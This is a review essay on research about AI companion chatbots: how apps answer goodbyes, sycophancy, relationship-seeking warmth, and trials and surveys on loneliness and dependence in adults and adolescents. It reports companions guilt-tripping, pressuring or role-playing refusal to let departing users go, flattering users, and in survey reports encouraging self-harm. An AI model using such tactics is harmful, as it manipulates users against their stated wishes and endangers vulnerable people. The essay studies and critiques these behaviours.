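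Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, which gives their developers a reason to prolong conversations. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Goodbyes are a useful place to look for the effects of this incentive, because the user has just made clear that they want to stop.

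*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
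| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but although the apps were real, the users were simulated. The definition of manipulation is also broad. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might do out of politeness. Even if these replies are not counted, about a quarter of all goodbyes drew a worse response, such as guilt-tripping, pressure to answer, or a role-played refusal to let the user go.

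To test whether such replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Replies that used guilt or restraint also kept people chatting, but had smaller effects. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave.

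The paper describes the effect as an increase of up to 14 times, but this amounts to less than a minute and a half with a companion that participants had only just met, and it doesn't show that anybody became attached. A second experiment found the same effect after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so the tactic doesn't seem to depend on a bond.

In another experiment, people who read clingy or coercive goodbyes were more inclined to give up the app than those who read a neutral one, but people who read the "one more thing" line were not. Competition between apps might therefore eliminate the clingy and coercive goodbyes but keep the "one more thing" line, which is the most effective.

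### What the lab controls and what the product adds

| Mechanism | Where it comes from | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Mostly the trained model, though instructions and memory can increase it | Tests of models, experiments on adults |
| Relational style | The model's default manner, which a persona can override | Adolescents and parents who read transcripts |
| Memory | The product, though models differ in how they respond to it | Tests of models with invented users |
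| Constant availability and no ending | The product | Theory and accounts from users |
| Pleas at goodbye | Unknown | Tests of apps with a simulated user, experiments on adults |

The division in the table is too neat, because a few lines of instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues made their sycophantic and critical chatbots from the same model, GPT-4o, by giving it different instructions. Kim and colleagues also used a single model, GPT-4.5, for both of their chatbot styles.

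De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative goodbyes come from the way companies train their models, from fine-tuning or from the developers' prompts. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none, which they take as a sign that the designers' intentions matter. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app. Alternatively, a model playing a jealous boyfriend may have learned to talk like one from fiction, without anybody planning it. Saying goodbye to the same model with and without the app's persona would help to settle this, and the test would be inexpensive for a company with access to both.

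### Why adolescents may be more susceptible

Adolescents might be more susceptible than adults because they are quicker to see a mind in a chatbot, care more about approval, and are still developing self-control.

Kim and colleagues cite research in which younger adolescents were more likely than older ones to attribute human qualities to chatbots, and some under 15 described chatbots as friends much like their human ones. In Kim and colleagues' own sample, however, age had no clear link with how human-like the chatbots seemed. The children were all between 11 and 15, so the study may have missed a difference between a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old. It also didn't compare the children's ratings with their parents'.

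Young adolescents are highly sensitive to what their peers think of them, so a companion that always approves and never rejects should appeal to them. The popularity of the relational style fits this. But the participants in the Stanford experiments had an average age of 38, so it is only a reasonable guess that flattery would sway a 14-year-old more than it swayed them.

Self-control matters most at the moment of leaving. If a simple hook can keep adults chatting after they have said goodbye, it will probably work at least as well on a tired 13-year-old. This too is an inference, since De Freitas and colleagues tested only adults, though they name adolescents as a priority for future work. Repeating the goodbye experiment with teenagers would test it, but that would mean deliberately manipulating children, and an ethics board might well refuse.

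## What experiments and long-term studies of adults show

A chatbot's flattery, warmth and clingy goodbyes may all make people more attached to it, but most experiments on these behaviors last a single sitting. Researchers have to follow the same people for weeks or months to learn whether chatbots leave them lonelier or more dependent. Several teams have done this with adults, and most of the average effects they found, good or bad, are small.

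### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these experiments, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have conversations that were personal (what are you most grateful for?), non-personal (how did historical events shape technology?) or open-ended. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

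The participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with life). People who used either voice did slightly better than those who used text. With time spent held constant, people who had the engaging voice finished 0.11 points lower than the text group on the five-point dependence scale and 0.03 points lower on the four-point loneliness scale. Scores on both scales varied between people by about three-quarters of a point (one standard deviation), so these differences are about 0.15 and 0.04 of a standard deviation. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones but 0.06 points less dependent, although talking about feelings every day might be expected to increase dependence.

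People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text, so the voice probably lengthened the conversations. If longer conversations do any harm, holding time constant leaves out some of the harm that the engaging voice causes.

More worryingly, participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But Fang and colleagues didn't randomise how long participants continued after the required five minutes, and someone having a bad month might both chat more and grow lonelier. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for problems that began later. The link is also modest, with each standard deviation of extra daily time associated with 0.03 points more loneliness and 0.10 points more dependence.

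Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the trial. Because every group used a chatbot, either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays.

The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use of the chatbot. OpenAI used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Among about 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any given sign rarely or never, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over about three months, most users' emotional use stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the rise.

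### Varying how much a model seeks a relationship

A larger British experiment gives better evidence about cause because the researchers randomised the chatbot's behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,028 adults who roughly matched the UK population and talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

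The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship, which includes joking, claiming feelings and experiences, confiding in the user, and showing an interest in them. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it writes makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder and more formal. This let the researchers set the "dose" from −1 to +1, and participants couldn't easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

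| Outcome | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 standard deviations, not statistically significant |

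The extra appeal of relationship-seeking models faded, from an 11-point lead in engagement in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. This matters for training because labs usually collect raters' preferences after brief conversations, when a warm manner appeals most. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking models, though mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

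Moderate warmth had the strongest effects. Attachment peaked at about +0.5 on the warmth scale and was lower at +1, where the warmth may have seemed forced. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at about +0.3 on the same scale. Memory of earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes.

Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because over the month these people became sadder when conversations ended while liking the chatbot less. They estimate that one extra person fits this profile for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking model, with an odds ratio of 1.28. These numbers imply that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking model fit the profile, compared with about 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding one. The model's warmth caused that four-point difference, but most of the 23% would have fit the profile anyway.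 Some people would fit by chance, since sorting people by whether two noisy ratings rise or fall puts many of them in every category. For people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, the estimate was one extra person in every 11.

Emotional conversations also left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. To check whether this was harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to a model only once. The people who discussed politics had improved a little over the month, and those who discussed their feelings were about the same. So the emotional conversations may mostly have failed to help rather than done harm, though nobody randomised people between the two studies.

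### Evidence that chatbots help

Some of the researchers who studied how companions manipulate users who say goodbye also produced the best evidence that companions help. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to an AI companion, talk to another person, watch YouTube videos or do nothing, and measured their loneliness before and after. The companion relieved loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. People also underestimated how much it would help. In a second, seven-day experiment, the companion kept reducing loneliness compared with a control condition.

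To find out why the companion reduced loneliness, the team compared an empathetic companion with a very basic chatbot and an assistant that showed no empathy. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Asking people how lonely they are both before and after a chat may reveal what the researchers hope to find, so in a final experiment the team asked only afterwards. The companion still reduced loneliness.

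Relief after each chat may not add up to a lasting drop in loneliness. To test for a lasting change, a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student every day for two weeks, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, though 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups.

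Sam did improve students' mood more than journaling did, and it wrote more empathetic messages than the human partners, but the students offered Sam much less empathy in return. Li suspects that caring for someone else is part of what relieves loneliness, which would explain why a chatbot that needs nothing can't provide that relief. Another possible explanation is that the student pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, so Sam had little loneliness to relieve.

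*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial that found no lasting effect. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

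Chatbots can also help people deal with each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest used the AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The experiment covered a single conversation, so it doesn't show what months of practice would do.

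None of these trials focused on severely isolated adults, who might benefit most because they have the fewest alternatives. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, suggests companions could be valuable for isolated elderly people, but says nobody yet knows whether they help the severely lonely.

### Taking AI away

In most of these trials, researchers give people a chatbot and measure what changes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead studied people who stopped using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

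Loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person (by 0.18 of a standard deviation) and felt better supported. Their mood and wider well-being didn't clearly change. In a follow-up of 442 people two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16.

About four in five participants had used AI for social purposes at some point, but this was a small part of their use. Relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the topics in their conversations, and 84% said productivity was their most frequent use. When people described how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. If the result is right, even using a chatbot for practical questions, such as ones about recipes, can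 slightly reduce human contact.

There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have reported the improvement they thought they should feel. The researchers had planned for an effect three times as large, and a study of this size can't measure one of 0.10 very precisely. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although a reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. The benefit was no larger for people who used AI for longer each day, which is some evidence against the theory that time spent causes the harm, but it was larger for people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer.

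### Lonely people seek out chatbots

Comparing people who use companion chatbots with people who don't is much easier than running a trial, but the results are hard to interpret because of self-selection. Lonely people are more likely to turn to a chatbot, so users would be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots had no effect.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The companions may have made them feel worse, or people with few friends and low spirits may look for support wherever they can find it. By contrast, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that a large study of Japanese adults linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among the lonely.

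Aalto University describes a study of Reddit posts by Replika users, whose writing came to focus more on relationships but showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than that of comparison groups. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had started using one during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Comparison groups can only partly correct for such events, since a person's earlier posts may not show that a breakup is coming.

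Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated than before tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated four months after the increase. This pattern is consistent with isolation and social chatbot use each increasing the other.

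However, the finding that chatbot use predicts later emotional isolation rests on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't clearly predict a further loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. They checked whether major life events might explain the pattern. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that a breakup predicted lower social connection but not more chatbot use. That makes breakups a less likely explanation, but depression that develops gradually could still produce the same sequence.

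The year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues provides weaker evidence of harm than its title suggests. Intensive use at the first survey had no clear direct link to well-being a year later, only an indirect one. People who used the app intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and people who used it intensively at the second survey had lower well-being at that time. Through this indirect link, each standard deviation of extra use at the start was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Self-selection could explain the association between use and well-being at the second survey.

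### Who drops out, and whom an average hides

| Study | Length | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 of 2,539 (39%) |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily use | 4 weeks | 89% of 2,028 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 500 of 625 (80%) |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 979 of 2,149 (46%) did all four surveys |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 439 of 1,182 (37%) |

Dropout matters most when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Zhang and colleagues found that the most intensive users at the first survey were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. The study exaggerates the harm from heavy use if the heavy users who left were doing fine, and understates it if they had got worse. The team applied a statistical correction, but it works only to the extent that the variables they measured explain who left. Much of the dropout had an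 ordinary cause, since 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the site where the team had recruited them.

Studies miss some of the people of greatest concern. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and somebody who depends on a chatbot to get through the night would probably refuse. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

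An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose that a warm chatbot worsened the emotional health of 5% of its users by a full standard deviation, which is a large decline, and left everybody else as they were. The average would fall by:

0.05 × 1 = 0.05 standard deviations

Kirk and colleagues estimated an average effect of zero on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05. This result is barely compatible with a large decline in one person in 20. If the chatbot also helped some people, their gains would offset the losses, and it could harm more people than that without changing the average.

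A trial with 981 people is too small to detect rarer harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be one or two people in a trial of that size. Researchers could look for these harms by recruiting heavy users of companion apps and reporting how many got much worse, as well as the average change.

### What can be said about cause

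The best-supported claim is that a chatbot's behaviour affects how attached adults become to it. Kirk and colleagues randomised that behaviour and saw a difference after four weeks of short conversations, among people not selected for loneliness. The difference was modest, and feeling sad when a conversation ends is much less serious than emotional dependence. But model developers control the setting that produced this difference.

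It also seems clear that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support this directly, and the better moods of the students who talked to Sam are consistent with it. Whether the relief lasts is much more doubtful, since neither the student trial nor the word-game trial found that a companion reduced loneliness more than a simple daily activity did.

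No trial has shown that a few weeks of chatbot use damages the mental health of the average adult. The trial in which people gave up AI is the best evidence that ordinary use makes people lonelier, but the effect was small and another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on it. The results on time spent chatting and Folk and Dunn's panel suggest that heavy use may well make some adults lonelier and more dependent. However, nobody has randomly assigned people to heavy use, and much of the pattern could arise because lonely people choose to chat more.

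A better test would randomly assign some heavy users of a companion app to a time limit and follow all of them for several months. A company that runs such an app could practically do this. All of these studies recruited adults, so it would still be unclear whether the results apply to minors.

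## What studies of children and teenagers show

There is much less research on minors than on adults. The strongest study of minors followed several thousand Chinese schoolchildren for about half a year. It found that distressed adolescents became more dependent on AI, but it did not find that dependence made them more distressed. However, the study dates from 2022, before most children could have talked to anything like a modern companion chatbot. The rest of the evidence is mainly one-off surveys and posts by people who appear to be teenagers describing their own use.

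### Whether distress or dependence comes first

A single survey can show that anxious teenagers depend more on AI, but only a panel study can show whether the anxiety or the dependence came first.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, gave paper questionnaires to 5,057 Chinese schoolchildren in spring 2022 and reached 3,843 of them again that autumn. The children's average age was 13. The researchers measured dependence on AI with five statements, such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". The share of children they counted as dependent rose from 17% to 24%.

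These percentages depend on a low threshold. Children rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and an average above 2 counted as dependence. A child who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent. Responses to individual statements are more informative. The share who said they had lost control over their use rose from 16% to 20%, and the share who said AI had harmed their studies or relationships rose from 9% to 14%.

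To find out which came first, Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, which fits two equations together:

dependence in autumn = a × dependence in spring + b × depression in spring

depression in autumn = c × depression in spring + d × dependence in spring

The full model also adjusts for age, gender and the family's social standing. The numbers a and c reflect how much people tend to stay as they were. The important numbers are b and d. If b is above zero, among children who were equally dependent in spring, the more depressed ones tended to be more dependent by autumn. If d is above zero, among children who were equally depressed in spring, the more dependent ones tended to be more depressed by autumn.

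Huang and colleagues found that a child who was one standard deviation more depressed in spring was about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent on AI in autumn than a classmate who had been equally dependent in spring (b = 0.104). The association between dependence in spring and depression in autumn was too small to distinguish from zero (d = 0.018). The results for anxiety were almost the same (b = 0.078, d = 0.018). Distressed children were also more inclined to use AI to escape their problems or to avoid being alone, and children with these motives tended to become more dependent. Using AI for fun or for information did not predict dependence.

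The paper concludes that panic over AI is unnecessary at present, which goes further than its results allow. Its definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaoai, and social robots. The printed definition also names ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, but neither was available in spring 2022, when the children were surveyed, so either the wording or the survey dates must be slightly wrong. Either way, few of these children could have had a companion that remembered them and could talk about anything.

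The study doesn't rule out a small harmful effect either. The published p-value implies a plausible range for d of about −0.01 to 0.045, and Huang and colleagues count anything from 0.03 to 0.07 as a small effect. The sample may also be a poor guide to other countries, since teenagers' habits differ a lot from place to place, as Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found in a survey that included the United States and Brazil.

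A simple cross-lagged model can make a lasting difference between children look like an effect of technology use on unhappiness, or the reverse. For example, some children may always be unhappier than their classmates and always use more technology, perhaps because of trouble at home. A newer version, the random-intercept model, compares each child with their own average to test whether a child who uses a technology more than usual later feels worse than usual. It needs at least three rounds of data.

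*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* applied this version of the analysis to 11,876 young people. When they used social media more than they usually did, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later (by 0.07 and 0.09 on the same kind of scale), but depressive symptoms did not predict later use. This is the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found for AI. Chatbots may differ from social media, but it would be unwise to rule out harm to minors before someone runs the same analysis on companion chatbots.

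### Panels since 2024

Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research up to September 2026 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. They call long-term evidence on adolescents "especially limited" and cite only the panel by Huang and colleagues. They also base their claim that distress precedes AI use more consistently than the reverse on that panel.

Two newer panel studies each surveyed students in higher education three times. Most of these students were probably adults. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by AI were less lonely at the next survey, by about 0.9 points on the loneliness scale for each standard deviation of support. But they were also more anxious in social situations, and this anxiety predicted more loneliness. This indirect link was weak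 (about 0.04 of a standard deviation). The overall pattern would be expected if chatbots comforted people while making it harder for them to face others, but it would also appear if shy students sought out AI more.

*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* found that more dependent students were less likely to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and that through this route dependence predicted slightly less anxiety. The questionnaire probably explains this, because it covers things like competitive pressure and insecurity about working without AI. A student who agrees with those items may just be working hard, so the result tells us little about young teenagers in romantic relationships with chatbots.

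Folk and Dunn found that adults who used chatbots more for company later felt more isolated, though on only one of their two measures. No comparable result has turned up for minors, showing either more isolation or less.

### Asking chatbots for mental health advice

Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice say it helps. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first nationally representative American survey on this, which asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought "advice or help" from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the survey, which most of the same team ran later in 2025.

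| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Had sought advice from AI | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Same, ages 18–21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Same, ages 12–17 (calculated) | About 8% | About 16% |
| Sought it at least monthly, as a share of everyone (calculated) | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Users who found the advice at least somewhat helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |

The papers emphasise the totals, which mix minors with adults. The figures for minors follow from the totals and the size of each age group. In the second survey, people aged 18 to 21 made up 40.4% of the weighted sample, so the share for ages 12 to 17 is:

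(19.2 − 0.404 × 24.1) ÷ 0.596 ≈ 16%

By this calculation, minors account for about three-quarters of the growth, and the share of minors who had sought advice roughly doubled in about nine months. But the share of all young people who seek such advice at least monthly did not grow, so most of the new users seem to seek it only occasionally. Both comparisons are rough because the second survey's questions were worded slightly differently and included stress, and the first survey had only 147 people aged 18 to 21.

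The helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that the advice benefited users. In November, 25% of users called it very helpful and 67% only somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues point out that young people may rate advice highly because the chatbot flatters them. Neither survey recorded what the chatbot said or whether the person felt better a week later, so a "very helpful" rating could well have come from a teenager whose chatbot agreed that all her friends were against her.

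The November survey's most worrying result may be that 63% of these users had told nobody about it. Only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor, while 28% had told a friend. Parents can't correct bad advice they don't know about. But privacy is part of the appeal, and some teenagers would probably not ask anyone if they had to tell a parent first.

Some chatbot users had access to care. Young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to have asked a chatbot (28%, compared with 19% overall). But about 70% of the chatbot users in the sample had not talked to a doctor.

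Direct survey questions about harm produce alarming figures that are hard to interpret. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 47% reported at least one chatbot-related harm and 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Just over 60% of the sample had used such chatbots. If the 14.7% is a share of everyone surveyed, nearly a quarter of users received this encouragement, which seems very high. Some may have been thinking of dark lines from a character in a fictional roleplay, and some teenagers give joke answers to surveys. Researchers would need chat logs to find out. But even if nine in ten of these reports were wrong, a chatbot would still have encouraged about 1.5% of the adolescents surveyed to harm themselves.

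### Teenagers' own accounts

Posts on the discussion site Reddit describe what overuse is like in far more detail than a questionnaire can. The largest analysis is *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). The Drexel University team collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities and used keywords to find those about attachment to chatbots. An AI model then picked out posts whose writers seemed to be aged 13 to 17. This left 3,930 posts by 3,523 people. The researchers paraphrased the posts they cite so that readers couldn't trace who wrote them.

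Some of the accounts come close to the definition of emotional dependence. One person used a chatbot almost daily and gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack on waking up to find the site down. A third kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams, and a fourth did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they spent the lessons thinking about the chatbot. One person felt guilty for pursuing somebody at school because this seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

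In their review, Saha and colleagues report similar accounts from teenagers who repeatedly failed to stop using the chatbots, slept badly, missed schoolwork and saw their friendships deteriorate. One couldn't stay off the site for more than an hour, and another pulled away from a friend after using Character.AI heavily. After deleting the app, one teenager still thought about the characters every day and felt they had "abandoned them".

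These accounts closely match those in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), an earlier Drexel study of Character.AI users, and probably come from it. One research group, using data from one website, seems to have produced most of the evidence, so it is less independent than it looks.

ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes research by Thao Ha and colleagues at Arizona State University, who heard directly from teenagers. The researchers warn of "relational displacement", in which adolescents talk to AI instead of having difficult conversations with other people. One example in the Star-Telegram is going to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner. Doing this once does little harm, but a teenager who does it after every argument may not learn how to make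 up.

Teenagers also describe benefits. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one person practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than doing so with a person, and came to understand their gender better. A third, who couldn't explain their panic attacks directly, described them through a roleplay scene. Several valued getting help when they needed it, without waiting for an appointment or a parent's permission.

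In most of these cases the chatbot helped with something outside the chat. This fits the view of the experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted, who had more confidence in systems that have a clear purpose and encourage real-world engagement than in ones that gradually replace relationships. But the same feature can both help and harm. One person said the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, and that it was now harder for real people to meet their expectations.

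### What Reddit posts can establish

These posts are good evidence that certain experiences happen. They show which features people blame and how someone can feel guilty about leaving a chatbot while knowing it is artificial. Test designers and survey researchers can use such accounts to write realistic scenarios and questions.

But the posts can't show how common any of this is. People are more likely to post about a habit when it has become a problem, and some of the communities exist to help users quit. The Drexel filter also gave extra weight to posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or damage to daily life, and the instructions for extracting quotations prioritized signs of dependence. In the final set, 1,730 posts touched on moral, social or academic problems caused by dependence, and 1,553 on the chatbot as an always available source of support. A different filter would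 have produced different totals, so these don't measure whether chatbots harm more teenagers than they help.

The ages of the people posting were also estimated by an AI model. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenagers' were correct, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. Its labels were based partly on clues such as mentions of exams and parents, so it may well have missed teenagers who write like adults or never mention school.

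The posts also cannot show whether chatbots caused the problems teenagers describe. A teenager who writes that Character.AI ruined her sleep may be right, or depression may already have been keeping her awake and she used the chatbot to pass the time.

### Which minors seem most at risk

Several groups of young people seem more drawn to AI than others:

- **Anxious and depressed adolescents** became more dependent in the panel by Huang and colleagues.
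- **Adolescents who have suffered emotional abuse** reported stronger dependence in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, and anxiety explained a small part of the link.
- **Adolescents who struggle with planning and self-control** are more likely to use generative AI and find it more useful for schoolwork, according to a study that Nagata and colleagues cite.
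- **Young people at raised risk of psychosis** had more than twice the odds of intensive use in another study in the same review. Its participants were young adults, so the result may not apply to minors.

One explanation for most of this list is that people overuse a technology to compensate for something missing from their lives. *The adaptive ecological trap* discusses this explanation in relation to adolescents. If it is right, taking the chatbot away would leave the original problem in place. Saha and colleagues make a similar point about the teenagers who couldn't stop, many of whom described loneliness, low mood or a wish for more support from their parents.

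However, most of these studies show who uses chatbots heavily, not who is harmed by them. A depressed 15-year-old might use one more than her classmates and still benefit more from it. To establish that she is at greater risk, researchers would have to show that the same amount of use harms her more than it harms them, and nobody seems to have done this with minors.

Younger adolescents may be an exception, since in the survey of 3,466 they were more likely than older ones to say that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts. They were reporting harmful replies, not just heavy use, though they may also be more likely to misread a question or a joke.

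### Why trials with minors are difficult

There does not seem to be a published randomised trial in which minors used a companion chatbot for days or weeks. The review by Nagata and colleagues mentions none. The experiment on relational style by Kim and colleagues included adolescents, but they only read short transcripts.

An ethics board would be very unlikely to let researchers give lonely 13-year-olds a companion chatbot for six months to see whether they withdraw from their friends. US rules for federally funded research generally allow studies that offer children no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or slightly more than minimal. Researchers could argue that a companion might benefit the participants, but then they would have to exclude the teenagers for whom it looks most dangerous, who most need to be studied.

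A trial with minors normally needs a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. If most young people who seek advice from a chatbot keep it secret, signing up would mean revealing it, and those with the most to hide would stay away. Researchers would also, rightly, have to step in when a participant wrote about suicide. This would make the trial safer than ordinary use, so it could underestimate the harm.

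However, refusing to run careful trials doesn't protect minors from uncontrolled changes to these products. Millions of minors already use them, and companies change them without asking an ethics board. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and at first removed GPT-4o from the standard menu, one person in the Drexel posts compared the update to an unwanted breakup.

### Designs that could replace them

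Researchers could avoid most of the ethical difficulty by reducing a risk instead of adding one. They could recruit teenagers who already use companions and randomly ask half of them to cut down, much as Zhao and colleagues did with adults. Cutting down could still harm some teenagers. One person in the Drexel posts said an app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut out minors, so a trial would need to screen participants and offer other support. A company could also randomly give some teenage users a version with gentler goodbyes or fewer claims of affection. Both groups would keep their chatbot, and neither would get anything worse than the product already on sale.

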